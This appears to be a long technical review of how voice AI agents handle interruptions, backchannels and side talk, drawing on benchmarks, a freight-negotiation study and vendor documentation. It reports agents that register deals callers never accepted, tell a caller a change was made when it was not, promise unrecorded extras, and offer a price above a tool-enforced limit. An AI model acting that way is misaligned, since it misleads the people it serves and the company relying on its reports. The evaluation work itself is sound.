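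The test has 278 tasks: 114 for a shop, 50 for an airline and 114 for a telecom company. Callers want to exchange a product, move a flight or change a phone plan. The agent has a policy to follow and tools for looking up and changing records. A call succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and, in some tasks, if the agent told the caller the right things. Sierra took the tasks from an earlier test in which agents type instead of speaking, so the results can be compared directly. GPT-5 completed 85% of them by typing. The three voice agents that Ray and colleagues tested completed 31% to 51% when the sound was clear and the callers waited their turn, and 26% to 38% in more realistic calls.

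### The simulated caller

GPT-4.1 writes the caller's lines from a short brief, and a speech synthesiser reads them out. The simulated caller reads a transcript of the agent's speech instead of hearing it. Both sides send audio in steps of 200 milliseconds, so they can talk at the same time. The voice services in the test measure time by the audio they have received, not by the clock, so the simulation can pause between steps while GPT-4.1 runs without leaving a gap in the sound.

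While the agent is talking, GPT-4.1 decides every two seconds whether the caller should interrupt and whether she should say something like "mm-hmm". About 0.7 times a minute, a separate random schedule adds a cough, sneeze or sniffle, or a remark to somebody near the phone, such as "Hold on a second" or "I'm on the phone".

These overlaps occur only in the "realistic" condition, which also adds a wider range of voices, most with strong accents, as well as street or indoor noise, muffled speech and lost fragments of sound. In the "clean" condition, callers have American accents and don't interrupt. Both conditions use phone-quality audio.

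### Responsiveness, selectivity and interrupt rate

Responsiveness is the average of two rates: the share of the caller's turns that get a reply, and the share of the caller's interruptions after which the agent stops talking within two seconds. Selectivity is the average share of backchannels, vocal noises and side talk that the agent ignores. The interrupt rate is the number of times the agent starts talking before the caller has finished, divided by the number of caller turns, so it can exceed 100%.

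The agents were OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio and xAI's Grok Voice Agent. All three companies have since released newer models. The table gives the results for realistic calls.

| Measure | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the caller's turns | 100% | 81% | 91% |
| Stops for interruptions | 100% | 56% | 75% |
| Responsiveness | 100% | 69% | 83% |
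| Ignores backchannels | 2% | 85% | 93% |
| Ignores coughs and other vocal noises | 5% | 34% | 58% |
| Ignores side talk | 10% | 45% | 21% |
| Selectivity | 6% | 54% | 57% |
| Interrupt rate | 14% | 21% | 84% |
| Average time to stop for an interruption | 0.42 s | 0.86 s | 1.15 s |

The OpenAI agent had perfect responsiveness but 6% selectivity because it stopped for almost any sound the caller made, as GPT-4o Realtime did in the scripted tests.

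The other two agents seem better at distinguishing interruptions from backchannels. xAI's stopped for 75% of the interruptions but only 7% of the backchannels. Some of that difference may come from the scoring, though. Ray and colleagues give an agent two seconds to stop for an interruption, but they count a stop after a backchannel, a cough or side talk as false only if it comes within one second. An agent that stopped for every sound after 1.2 seconds would therefore score perfectly on both interruptions and backchannels. xAI's agent took 1.15 seconds on average to stop for an interruption, so some of its stops at "mm-hmm" may have come too late to count.

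Coughs and side talk can also occur while the agent is silent, when the error is starting to speak within two seconds. The published rates combine both cases, so xAI's 21% for side talk doesn't show how often the agent broke off its own sentence and how often it answered a remark that wasn't meant for it.

xAI's agent also had by far the highest interrupt rate. It cut in on the caller nearly once per turn, and its rate was already 44% in the clean calls, where nobody talked over it. An agent can be hard to knock off its sentence and still be bad at waiting for the end of someone else's.

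### What the overlaps cost in completed tasks

Ray and colleagues then reran the retail tasks, adding one type of complication at a time to the clean condition. The turn-taking run added interruptions, backchannels, vocal noises and side talk together. The share of tasks completed fell from 45% to 33% for Google's agent (11 points before rounding) and from 71% to 57% for OpenAI's, but rose from 48% to 52% for xAI's.

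Each of these figures comes from 114 calls, and the same agent can score quite differently on the same tasks. The researchers ran the retail tasks twice in each condition. Over both clean runs, OpenAI's agent completed 67.5% of the tasks, Google's 42.1% and xAI's 50.0%. If the published clean scores come from one of the two runs, the agents must have scored about 64%, 40% and 52% in the other. OpenAI's agent would then have scored seven points lower in one clean run than in the other, which is half of the loss attributed to turn-taking in the comparison. xAI's agent would have scored about the same in that other run as it did with the overlaps added.

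Compared with both clean runs together, the losses shrink to about 10 points for OpenAI and 9 for Google, and xAI's gain shrinks to 2. Two runs of this size can differ by up to about 12 points by chance, or somewhat less here because the tasks were the same. The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI's and Google's agents completed fewer tasks because of overlaps, though how many fewer is uncertain. It gives no reason to think that overlaps helped xAI's agent. The larger drop from clean calls to fully realistic ones, 13 to 25 points over both runs, is statistically significant for all three.

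The comparison also can't show which kind of overlap made performance worse. The two agents that got worse behaved in opposite ways, as OpenAI's stopped for everything and Google's talked through 44% of the interruptions.

In a separate analysis, two people marked the first serious mistake in each of 91 failed calls. That mistake was a failure to detect speech or a long silence in only five calls, compared with 29 for faulty reasoning and 26 for misheard words. But the list of errors they used had no category for a false stop, so if a stray "mm-hmm" made an agent drop the second half of a request, they would probably have recorded the mistake as faulty reasoning.

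### "Give me a moment"

The paper's sample call, with Google's agent, shows how overlap and failure are related. The caller, Mei Patel, has ordered a 1,000-piece jigsaw that may be too hard for her child, and she thinks she typed her address wrong. The agent talks over her opening with "Hello!" and then "I can help". After finding her account, it asks which problem to deal with first, and she says "Jigsaw first" during the last syllable of the question. Five seconds of silence follow. She tries again, and the agent asks her to confirm that she wants a puzzle with fewer pieces.

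Near the end of that question, she says "Give me a moment." The agent is silent for about a second, then says "Sure, take your time" just as she starts to answer, "Yes, the one wi-". She breaks off because the agent is talking, and never finishes the sentence.

Ray and colleagues count the agent's response as an error because the simulator had marked "Give me a moment" as a remark to someone else. But the agent had no way of knowing this, since the caller said it without naming anyone, just when she was due to answer the agent. People say the same thing to a clerk when they need to look something up. "Hold on a second", another phrase on the simulator's list, is also ambiguous, while "I'm on the phone" can only be meant for someone else. A test of whether an agent recognises side talk should use remarks that a careful human listener could recognise as side talk.

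It isn't clear that the agent stopped because of the remark. In the paper's summary table, it stops at the word "puzzle", but in the full transcript it reaches the end of its question. It had time to finish at the pace it keeps elsewhere in the call. If the transcript is right, the agent finished asking and waited.

The agent's reply, "Sure, take your time", was a reasonable response to ambiguous words, and scoring it as a failure to recognise side talk is a mistake. The reply did do harm, because it drowned out the caller's answer and the agent then moved on to another question. Silence would have been safer, as it usually is when "hold on" could be meant for either listener. But the simulator largely caused the collision. It inserted the remark on a random schedule without making the caller any busier, so she answered one second after the agent fell silent, which is her standard waiting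 time. A real caller who had asked for a moment would probably have taken one, and the agent's reply would have fitted into the pause.

Some of the agent's other marks in this call are also doubtful. The agent asks "Is that the one?" and goes on to say that an exchange is possible. Patel says "Yeah, that's it" over the first few words about the exchange. The agent keeps talking, and the test counts this as a failure to yield, but Patel was agreeing and needed to hear what the agent said next.

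The call failed because of mistakes that had little to do with overlap. Later the agent asks whether she would like a 500-piece jigsaw, she says "Yes, please", and it again says nothing for five seconds. She moves on to her address, and the agent never makes the exchange. It also tells her that it has changed the address on an order when it hasn't. It makes one of the four changes the task required.

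### How often the simulated caller cuts in

In *Prompts versus Rules* (October 2026), Wang, Khasanova and colleagues at the business phone company Dialpad checked whether simulated callers behave as their designers intend. In 20 successful retail calls from τ-Voice, with 346 agent turns in total, the simulated caller interrupted 219 times, about 11 times a call, and gave 13 backchannels, fewer than one a call.

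In τ-Voice, backchannels made up under 6% of the simulated caller's overlaps, which is nearly the reverse of human behaviour. Backchannels and brief agreements occurred in 73% of the overlaps that Levinson and Torreira sampled from phone calls.

The prompts explain much of the imbalance. To decide on an interruption, GPT-4.1 considers whether the caller has heard enough to understand the agent or to have a response ready, which is true at many points in a routine service call. The only restraint in this prompt is a warning not to keep cutting in when the agent has said just a few words. The backchannel prompt is far stricter. The agent must have finished at least two substantial sentences, its turn must not contain a question, the caller must have been quiet recently, and GPT-4.1 should answer no when in doubt. If both answers are yes, the caller interrupts. GPT-4.1 made 1,277 checks in the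 20 calls and approved a backchannel in 16, but in three of those the caller interrupted instead.

Ray and colleagues describe their simulated caller as more patient than real users. She may be patient about long delays and repeated questions, but she rarely lets the agent finish. Many of her interruptions are mild. In the Patel call, six of the eight came at or near the end of a question, where she was answering a little early, as people often do. An agent with one syllable left can pass such a test just by finishing its sentence, so the yield rate is a weak guide to how an agent would handle "no, stop, that's the wrong order" in the middle of an explanation.

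The shortage of backchannels matters more for comparing the agents. If the caller averaged 0.65 backchannels a call throughout the benchmark, each agent heard about 180 in 278 calls. The gap between xAI's 93% and Google's 85% would then amount to about 15 sounds, and the two-point gap in the airline calls to less than one. OpenAI's 2% is far too low to be chance, but it did the agent little harm here because the caller so rarely said "mm-hmm". With a person who says it every ten or fifteen seconds, the same agent could hardly finish an explanation. The task scores therefore probably understate the harm of false stops, and the losses in the turn-taking run mostly reflect interruptions.

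Wang and colleagues propose replacing the prompts with fixed rules. Whenever the agent pauses for 200 milliseconds mid-speech, their program checks how long the agent has been talking, how many words it has said and whether it is asking a question. The program then plays a recorded "mm-hmm", interrupts or does nothing. Depending on the setting, this produced 0.55 to 0.84 backchannels per agent turn, compared with 0.04 in τ-Voice, and 0.24 to 0.54 interruptions, compared with 0.63. The developer can turn either behaviour up or down. However, the program never interrupts a question, so it would leave out the early answers that people give naturally.

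The audit is small and covers only successful retail calls. Wang and colleagues didn't compare either caller with recordings of people or measure how an agent's score would change with a different caller. Their counts show the direction of τ-Voice's bias but not its size in points.

### Scores since March 2026

τ-Voice is now part of a larger set of tests that Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* introduced, together with corrections to the original tasks. OpenAI calls the set Tau3. Scores on the voice tasks have risen fast. Ray and colleagues later reported that the best result had climbed from 30% for OpenAI's gpt-realtime-1.0, released in August 2025, to 67% for xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 in April 2026. They attribute the last 29 points of that rise to xAI's adding explicit reasoning to its speech model.

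The result depends on who runs the test. According to BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads*, the same Grok model scored 52.1%, 15 points lower, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the test itself.

The second version of τ-Voice changed so much that its scores can't be compared with those of the first. According to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 50 tasks in each of the three domains, and GPT-5.5 plays the caller in one of two voices. The testers average three trials, and they discard and rerun any call in which they find that the caller contradicted its instructions.

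On 10 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-Live-1, working with the text model GPT-6 Astra, ranked first on Tau3. By late November, it had lost first place on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard (in Chinese, *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*).

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Phonic 1 (High) | 79.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra (medium effort) | 74.5% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 68.6% |
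| GPT-Live-1 with Sol (low effort) | 59.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% |

The list seems to mix the two versions of the test, since older models such as GPT-Realtime-1.5 still have their scores from the first version. GPT-Live-1 also ran under special conditions, with a caller that generates its speech in real time and extra instructions telling the voice model to pass reasoning and tool use to the text model. Its three-point lead over Grok Voice 3.0 is therefore not a fair comparison.

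The two GPT-Live-1 entries are easier to compare because they use the same voice model and differ only in the text model behind it and its effort setting. Their scores are 15 points apart. Most of the difference between a 59% agent and a 75% agent on this test must come from reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show that an agent has become better at continuing to talk when the caller says "mm-hmm".

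Voice agents succeed more often with human callers than with the simulated caller, at least on simpler tasks such as booking a dental check-up. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports success rates of about 75% to 95% for the models it names. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed 38.8% of the τ-Voice tasks when Artificial Analysis ran that test, and later reached 85.1% with human callers. The tasks in the two tests differ too much to tell how much of that gap is due to the caller.

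To measure turn-taking, Artificial Analysis uses a subset of the scripted Full-Duplex-Bench tests that leaves out side talk and background speech. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scores 95.7% on this subset, although it stopped for 98% of the backchannels in τ-Voice. The main reason for the gap is probably that the two benchmarks define success differently. An assistant that falls silent at "mm-hmm" and then resumes its answer passes the scripted test, while τ-Voice counts the stop as an error.

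## Phone agents measured from the caller's side: when "ok" closed a deal

A false stop in a τ-Voice call can make the agent lose its place. In the freight negotiations run by Popoca Moran and colleagues, an "ok" spoken over the agent could also close a deal the caller had not accepted.

The researchers work for Freight Technologies, which develops automated freight brokering. Its software already negotiates rates over WhatsApp with carriers, the trucking companies that haul the goods. If a carrier hasn't agreed after 30 minutes, a voice agent phones the carrier with the same target and maximum price. The study compares three ways of building that agent in Spanish.

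### The three agents and the recorded carrier

Two of the agents are cascades, one built with the Pipecat toolkit and one with LiveKit's. Both use the same speech recogniser, language model and synthetic voice. The third uses GPT-Live for the conversation and passes its tool calls to the cascades' language model. All three have the same instructions and four tools. One tool checks a price before the agent offers it and rejects anything above 21,000 pesos. Another registers an agreement and ends the call.

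A program played the part of the carrier, using telephone-quality recordings of one of the researchers, so each agent heard the same voice. The program also timed the agents from the carrier's end of the line, because the toolkits' own figures leave out most of the audio's travel time. LiveKit reported a median wait of 2.4 seconds for an answer, but the carrier waited 3.1 seconds. OpenAI publishes a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live, but the carrier waited 2.4 seconds.

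In the main part of the study, the carrier never talked over the agent. A separate set of 15 calls per agent tested overlap. Six times in each call, once the agent had been talking for a second without a pause, the program did one of three things:

- It played an interruption, such as "Listen, does that include the tolls?"
- It played a backchannel, such as "ajá", "mjm" or "sí".
- It played nothing. This was the control, which shows how often an agent would have stopped at that moment anyway.

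Each came up twice per call. The researchers counted a stop if the agent fell silent within three seconds of the event and stayed silent for at least 0.7 seconds.

### What the default settings do

Each agent ran with its default settings. In Pipecat, the voice detector confirms that someone is talking after 0.2 seconds of speech, and the agent then stops, whatever the words are. LiveKit's default minimum is 0.5 seconds. Neither toolkit requires a minimum number of words.

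LiveKit also has the classifier that tries to tell backchannels from interruptions. According to LiveKit, it is on by default only for agents that run on the company's cloud service or in development mode, and other agents fall back to plain voice detection. Popoca Moran and colleagues ran their agent on their own computer and did not test the classifier, so their LiveKit results describe the fallback. Agents hosted with LiveKit have the classifier on by default and might do better.

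The half-second minimum hardly protected the LiveKit agent from interruption, even though "sí" can be shorter than that. One possible reason is that, according to LiveKit's *Turns overview*, a finished transcript can interrupt the agent even when the voice detector has missed the speech. A very short "sí" might therefore have stopped the agent as soon as the recogniser transcribed it.

GPT-Live has no thresholds to adjust, but OpenAI's prompt template for it includes an interruption policy that developers can rewrite. The researchers gave GPT-Live the same prompt as the cascades, so different instructions might change its results.

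### What stopped the agents

Each agent should have had 30 events of each kind, but the table leaves out those that came when the agent wasn't speaking or was saying goodbye.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped for an interruption | 26 of 27 | 22 of 22 | 25 of 26 |
| Stopped for a backchannel | 26 of 28 | 21 of 22 | 20 of 29 |
| Stopped with nobody speaking | 0 of 28 | 0 of 22 | 13 of 29 |
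| Median time to stop for an interruption | 0.34 s | 0.88 s | 1.24 s |
| Median silence after stopping for a backchannel | 2.15 s | 3.33 s | 1.24 s |

All three agents rarely missed an interruption, but the cascades stopped for backchannels about as reliably as for interruptions. They never stopped in the control, so the backchannels almost certainly caused their stops.

GPT-Live stopped during 20 of 29 backchannels, but the control suggests that many of those stops were not reactions to the "ajá". GPT-Live also stopped 13 times in 29 when nobody spoke, because it tends to pause for about a second in the middle of its replies. If it paused equally often during the backchannels, about 13 of the 20 stops would have happened anyway, leaving about seven that the "ajá" might have caused. With so few events, those seven could also be chance (p = 0.13). The pauses after a backchannel were about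 as long as its unprompted pauses, which had a median of 1.31 seconds.

The same habit makes GPT-Live's interruption result harder to interpret. A quarter of its stops came within 0.39 seconds of the start of the interruption. In the main calls, though, the network and OpenAI's service typically added about 1.4 seconds between the carrier's last word and the agent's reply, not counting the model's decision time. The quickest stops were therefore probably pauses that began before the interruption could have had any effect. GPT-Live did go on to answer the carrier, so it wasn't ignoring him, but the count of 25 stops in 26 interruptions probably overstates how often it fell silent because he spoke.

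Most of LiveKit's 0.88 seconds comes from the half-second minimum and the round trip to a LiveKit server, which took about a quarter of a second in a calibration test.

A carrier on the phone can't tell whether his "ajá" caused a pause, and pauses can lead to overlap. In the 77 main calls, GPT-Live's speech overlapped the carrier's 26 times. In 22 of these cases, the agent had paused mid-reply, the program treated two seconds of silence as the end of the turn, and the agent resumed just as the carrier's next line began. A person would often mistake such a pause for the end of the turn too.

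### What the agents said next

One of the researchers listened to how the agent resumed after a stop and sorted the result. GPT-Live continued its sentence in 10 of 19 cases, Pipecat in 5 of 26 and LiveKit in 5 of 21. In most of the other cases, the agent repeated itself, said something new, or treated the backchannel as the carrier's answer. Pipecat treated it as an answer 10 times, LiveKit 5 times and GPT-Live once.

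In one Pipecat call, the agent had only said "Carlos, I can offer you" when the carrier said "mjm". It stopped, then said "So, to confirm" and offered him 17,500 pesos, as though he had already responded to a price. In a GPT-Live call, the agent said it was glad the carrier saw things that way, the carrier said "ajá", and the agent went on to add priority on the next available route to its offer. That "ajá" came between two sentences, where a person would also have left room for it.

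### How an "ok" became consent

The most serious failure turned up by accident, while the researchers were reviewing these resumptions. In one Pipecat call, the carrier had turned down 17,000 pesos and asked for 18,000. The recogniser kept the refusal and lost the 18,000. The call then went as follows:

1. The language model wrote a whole reply, which raised the offer and ended with the question "Do we agree on that amount and those conditions?"
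2. The synthesiser began to read it out. The carrier heard "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen..."
3. The program played "Ok" over the agent, which fell silent 0.8 seconds after the "Ok" began.
4. The recogniser transcribed the "Ok", and the system stored it as the carrier's turn.
5. The conversation log now held the agent's entire reply, including the question that the carrier had never heard, followed by "Ok."
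6. The language model, working from that log, had a question and what looked like a yes. It called the tool that registers an agreement, at 16,500 pesos.
7. The agent hung up just as the carrier's next line started.

The carrier had heard neither the full price nor a question. The deal was registered at 1,500 pesos less than he had asked for, and he had no chance to object. This is the same problem as in the removal firm example, with its "ok" after "Thursday", but in real software. The language model's interpretation of the record of what had been said was reasonable, so the mistake came from the record itself.

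The log held the whole reply, but according to Pipecat's documentation, the toolkit stores only the words that were actually spoken. The researchers used Pipecat 1.6.0, and the current documentation covers releases up to at least 1.15, so the behavior may have changed between versions. The way they set up their agent may also explain the difference. Either way, a developer can't rely on the documentation to know that the log is correct, and needs to cut the agent off mid-sentence and check what the log contains.

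An "ok" or "sí, sí" spoken while the agent was talking led directly to an agreement in 3 of Pipecat's 15 calls, 2 of LiveKit's 15 and none of GPT-Live's. The researchers also checked every agreement for any sign that the carrier had accepted it.

| | Pipecat | LiveKit | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that ended in an agreement | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Agreements the carrier had not accepted | 5 | 7 | 1 |
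| Of these, after an "ok" spoken over the agent | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The carrier had not accepted in 13 of the 35 agreements, and only 5 of those 13 followed an "ok" spoken while the agent was talking. In the other eight, the agent acted on part of a line that was not an acceptance when heard in full, or on a line in which the carrier had not yet accepted. For example, a carrier might say "I'd take it if you paid the tolls" and the agent might act on "I'd take it". Better recognition of backchannels would not prevent that mistake.

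### How much weight the counts can bear

The 16,500-peso call shows that the failure can happen, and the log shows how, but how often it happens is much less certain.

The researchers did not run statistical tests on the agreement counts. If the five "ok" agreements had fallen at random among the 45 calls, GPT-Live would have had none of them about 12% of the time. The 45 calls also cover only five scripts, which each agent went through three times.

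Popoca Moran and colleagues tested eight hypotheses fixed in advance. Testing eight at once raises the chance that at least one succeeds by luck, so they required p to be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625 for each. The only one that passed was that GPT-Live pauses for less time than LiveKit when it stops for a backchannel. GPT-Live was also better at continuing its sentence, but the differences missed the threshold (p = 0.031 against Pipecat and 0.090 against LiveKit). The hypothesis that it stops for fewer backchannels didn't pass either. With 15 calls per agent, a real difference could easily miss this threshold, so the other seven results don't show that the agents are equally good.

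The set-up also limits the results. One person recorded all the carrier's lines with a headset microphone, and the audio didn't pass through a phone network. He also judged how the agents resumed. He wasn't told which agent he was hearing, but he could probably have recognised GPT-Live because its voice is different from the other two. GPT-Live's calls took place 18 days after the others.

As in the scripted tests, the backchannels were artificially timed. The program played them one second into a stretch of speech, often mid-phrase. A real carrier would be more likely to say "ok" just after hearing a price, and might mean yes. Some early agreements would then be correct, and the wrong ones would be harder to spot.

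All the researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software, which they declare as a possible competing interest. The company makes none of the three products, though, and the finding that voice agents register deals nobody accepted reflects poorly on its own line of work. The researchers published their code and per-call data but not the recordings, so others can check the calculations more easily than the judgements.

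### Recording only what the caller heard

One safeguard against a repeat of the failed call is to cut the agent's reply in the log at the point where the caller stopped hearing it. The "Ok" would then have followed "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen...", and would have been harder to mistake for a yes to a question.

According to their makers, both toolkits do this, but they estimate where to make the cut. In *Chat context contains text that wasn't spoken due to interruption*, a thread on LiveKit's forum, a developer complains that unspoken text stayed in the log after an interruption. The reply explains that LiveKit's estimate of how much has played can be off by a word or two, especially in languages other than English. CARS24's *When Voice AI Loses Track of Reality*, an engineering account of a voice system, reports that the system's estimates were routinely off by several words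 under realistic load. Even an error of a word or two can do harm in a negotiation, where only two words separate "sixteen thousand" from "sixteen thousand five hundred".

Some speech synthesisers can identify the text spoken before an interruption. In Deepgram's *Interruption handling*, the application sends the synthesiser the playback position when the caller cut in, and the synthesiser returns the exact text spoken up to then and the text remaining. That position is uncertain on a phone line because some audio is always in transit.

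An accurate log would not be enough either. According to its documentation, LiveKit cuts the history to what the user heard, yet the LiveKit agent registered a deal after an overlapping "ok" in two calls. If the cut worked as described, the language model treated "ok" as acceptance of an offer that was unfinished in its history.

### Overlapping speech as consent

The safer rule is that anything said while the agent is talking never counts as consent to something binding. The carrier's "ok" may still be useful, for instance as a sign that he is following.

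The obvious ways to get rid of the "ok" have side effects. If a developer turns interruptions off in Pipecat, the agent finishes its sentence, but the toolkit still transcribes what the caller said and answers it afterwards as a normal turn, so the "ok" would still be treated as a reply to the offer. Muting the caller while the agent speaks discards the "ok", but it also discards corrections such as "wait, that's the wrong route".

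Requiring a minimum number of words would also discard a flat "no". *Debugging short utterances in voice agents*, a LiveKit guide (Campbell, 2026), explains that when the system drops such a reply, the agent waits in silence for an answer it has already received. The same would happen if a carrier said "sí" a little early, during the last word of "Do we agree?"

Keeping the words and marking them as overlapping would be better. The language model could then respond to a "no" or a question, while the program that registers agreements would not count an overlapping "yes". The carrier who answered early would have to hear the question again but wouldn't be left in silence.

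The program also has to allow for delay when it decides whether speech overlapped. On the LiveKit path, audio took about 0.12 seconds to reach the carrier and 0.14 to come back. An "ok" that arrived 0.1 seconds after the agent finished its question would look like an answer, but the carrier would have said it about 0.15 seconds before he heard the question end. The delay is longer on a real phone call, so more of these early responses would pass as answers. A carrier who says "ok" that early has probably understood the question, but he may have missed a condition at the end of it.

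### Confirming before anything binding

Asking for confirmation is standard advice for voice agents. For one of its earlier voice models, OpenAI recommends that developers define clear points at which the agent must confirm before it changes any records. In the failed call, the text of the agent's reply did end with a request for confirmation, but the carrier never heard it. An instruction to confirm is therefore not enough on its own, because the model can judge only from the log whether it has confirmed.

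Popoca Moran and colleagues conclude that, before accepting a deal, the program that registers agreements should itself check that the carrier heard the final amount in full and accepted it with more than a backchannel spoken over the agent. They would apply this check to all three agents, including GPT-Live, for which OpenAI also makes confirmations the application's job.

The agent could say the total in one short sentence ("That's sixteen thousand five hundred pesos, all in. Do you accept?") and then stop talking. The program would register the deal only if that sentence had played to the end and the carrier answered afterwards. If he talked over it, the agent would ask again. A short sentence gives the carrier less time to say "ok" to only part of it.

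Reading the amount back also catches amounts the agent misunderstood for reasons other than overlap. The cascades got about 13% of the spoken amounts wrong in their transcripts, compared with 3% for GPT-Live. When the carrier corrected himself from 18,000 to 18,500, some replies showed which figure the agent had understood. Among those, the cascades kept 18,000 in 11 of 12, while GPT-Live used 18,500 in all seven. In the failed call, the carrier wanted 18,000 and could have said so if the agent had read back 16,500.

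Confirming an amount might lengthen the call by five to ten seconds, including the time to say the amount and reply to it. The carrier typically waited about two seconds for an answer without a tool call and about three for one with a tool call. That is a short delay for a freight contract, but it would be tiresome for every item added to a shopping list. The researchers haven't yet tested any of these safeguards, and plan to measure how much confirming amounts reduces errors.

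GPT-Live needs a further check because it can talk while it waits for a tool. In 61 of its 77 main calls, it promised the carrier some extra, such as priority on a later route, that the tool had not recorded. Pipecat did this in 16 calls and LiveKit in 20. Once, after the tool had rejected its proposed prices, GPT-Live still offered 24,000 pesos, 3,000 over the limit. A program that checks only the registration of agreements would keep such a deal out of the company's records, but the carrier would already have heard the offer, so the agent should get the tool's approval before it says a price.

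## What developers say and how users judge the result

In the freight calls, GPT-Live had the same prompt as the cascades. OpenAI expects developers to write a prompt specifically for it, and the starting template has two sentences about overlap: "Stop speaking when the user interrupts. Listen to what they say."

### OpenAI's template and its optional rules

The template doesn't define an interruption. A developer who wants to make sure that the assistant talks through "mm-hm" has to add an instruction herself. In OpenAI's sample prompt for a brainstorming partner, for example, the assistant should yield at once to a new idea, a correction or "wait" but treat a brief "mm-hmm" as a sign to keep going. The template does have a heading called "Backchannel policy", but it covers the sounds that the assistant makes while the user talks, so a developer could fill it in and wrongly believe that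 she had dealt with the user's "mm-hm".

The guide includes an optional rule that GPT-Live should not treat a cough, music or nearby conversation as a new request. OpenAI advises adding such rules only when testing shows a need. This rule covers what the assistant should answer, but not whether it should keep talking or stop when people nearby are speaking.

Under a second optional rule, an assistant that listens in the background should respond when the user raises a supported topic or addresses it directly, and otherwise keep listening. Responding whenever the user raises a supported topic conflicts with the norm about addressees. A recipe assistant that did this would answer a cook who asked Tom, "Pancakes need two eggs, don't they?"

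There is no separate rule for side talk. The phrase "nearby conversation" most naturally means other people talking to each other. In its September announcement, OpenAI invites people who try the demo to talk briefly to someone nearby and then continue, but it doesn't say what GPT-Live should do while they talk to that person.

According to the guide, instructions in a prompt can encourage GPT-Live to yield but don't give precise control over when it stops. It may go on speaking briefly after an interruption. OpenAI recommends testing short words such as "stop" as well as longer requests, in the voice the product will use. If an application needs guaranteed silence while a tool runs, OpenAI tells developers to control the playback themselves. The hotline that reads out painkiller doses could likewise cut the sound in its own software.

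OpenAI also varies the rules by the assistant's role. Its sample debate partner objects while the user is still making her case, but stops if she says "stop" or "wait" or asks to finish. Its Hindi tutor waits through long pauses and false starts until the learner asks how the phrase sounded.

### Google's two mechanisms

Google's Gemini Live handles overlapping speech in two ways. The first is ordinary voice activity detection. According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, when the detector finds that the user is interrupting, the server cancels the reply and discards the rest. Developers can adjust the detector's sensitivity, or switch it off and signal the start and end of the user's speech themselves. *Gemini.Types.Live.Enums.ActivityHandling*, a documentation page for the third-party programming library gemini_ex, also lists an option that prevents speech from interrupting the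 reply. By default, any start of speech interrupts it.

The second mechanism, Proactive Audio, lets the model decide not to respond to something irrelevant. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities*, it is built into Gemini 3.8 Live, but developers have to turn it on for an older model. Google Cloud says it helps keep background noise and "external chatter" from interrupting Gemini, and stops Gemini from answering the chatter. Google Cloud also says it improves how Gemini handles real interruptions as opposed to fillers such as "umm", though the page's wording is muddled.

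Google doesn't explain how the two mechanisms work together. Suppose Tom speaks, the detector cancels the recipe, and the model then classifies his remark as irrelevant. The cook would get neither the rest of the recipe nor an answer. Google Cloud's claim implies that Proactive Audio prevents the cancellation at least some of the time, but a developer would have to test how often.

Google Cloud's worked example has the same weakness as OpenAI's topic rule. The developer has told Gemini to join in only about Italian cooking. One person says that she loves cooking, a second says that his favourite is French cuisine, and Gemini stays silent. She then says, "I really like Italian food; do you know how to make a pizza?" and Gemini offers a recipe. But she was talking with the second person, and "you" could easily have meant him, so the example shows that the model can recognise a topic, which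 is easier than recognising who is being addressed.

When a reply is cancelled in Google's system, the server also discards any pending tool calls, so if the detector mistakes "mm-hm" for an interruption, the user may lose a lookup she asked for. GPT-Live keeps its background work running by default.

The session history also keeps whatever the server had already sent to the user's device. Some of that audio may still be in a queue when the user interrupts, and Google tells developers to clear the queue. The user never hears the cleared words, but they stay in the history, which is how the freight agent mistook "ok" for consent.

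### Amazon and xAI

Amazon (2025) announced a setting for Nova 2 Sonic called pause sensitivity, which has three levels. LiveKit's *Amazon Nova Sonic* explains that "high" replies quickly and might interrupt slower speakers, while "low" waits longer and suits hesitant ones. The setting therefore controls when the assistant starts talking, not whether it stops for "mm-hm". Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists graceful handling of interruptions and robustness to background noise among the model's strengths but gives no rules for either.

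xAI's quick-start example uses voice activity detection on xAI's server, which LiveKit's *Grok Voice Agent API* describes as the default. Vision Agents, another toolkit for building voice assistants, has a separate setting for whether detected speech cancels Grok's reply, and it is off by default. Two products or two benchmark runs using the same Grok model could therefore behave quite differently when the user says "wait".

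OpenAI and Google publish enough detail to compare them case by case.

| Overlap | OpenAI on GPT-Live | Google on Gemini 3.8 Live | Left to the app builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Stop and listen | Cancel the reply | Whether to cancel a task as well |
| Backchannel | Keep going, in one sample prompt | Separate fillers from real interruptions | Adding and testing the rule |
| Side talk | No specific rule | No reply to "external chatter" | Whether to talk on or pause |
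| Background speech | Not a new request, as an optional rule | No reply to irrelevant speech | Whether to talk on or pause |

The companies say the most about interruptions, the easiest case. On side talk and background speech, they mainly discuss whether the assistant should reply.

### The companies' evidence

For its July launch, OpenAI had people compare GPT-Live with ChatGPT's earlier Advanced Voice Mode in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. The comparison covered overall preference, turn-taking, interruptions, conversational flow and naturalness. OpenAI reports that people "strongly preferred" GPT-Live and its smaller version. The text of the announcement omits how many people took part, how large their preference was, and whether they knew which system they were judging.

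The result is believable because Advanced Voice Mode could mistake a brief pause for the end of a turn and cut in. But GPT-Live also had a newer model and remastered voices, and people who like one system better overall tend to rate it higher on every question. The test also doesn't separate false stops from missed interruptions, and a system could win on "interruptions" just by cutting in on the user less often.

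Uberti and Malkani describe how OpenAI tested GPT-Live before launch by sending a growing share of ChatGPT Voice sessions to both it and the old system, while users heard only the old one. This was a good way to find overloaded servers, but it couldn't show how people react when GPT-Live stops talking, because every "mm-hm" and "wait" in those sessions was a response to the old system's speech.

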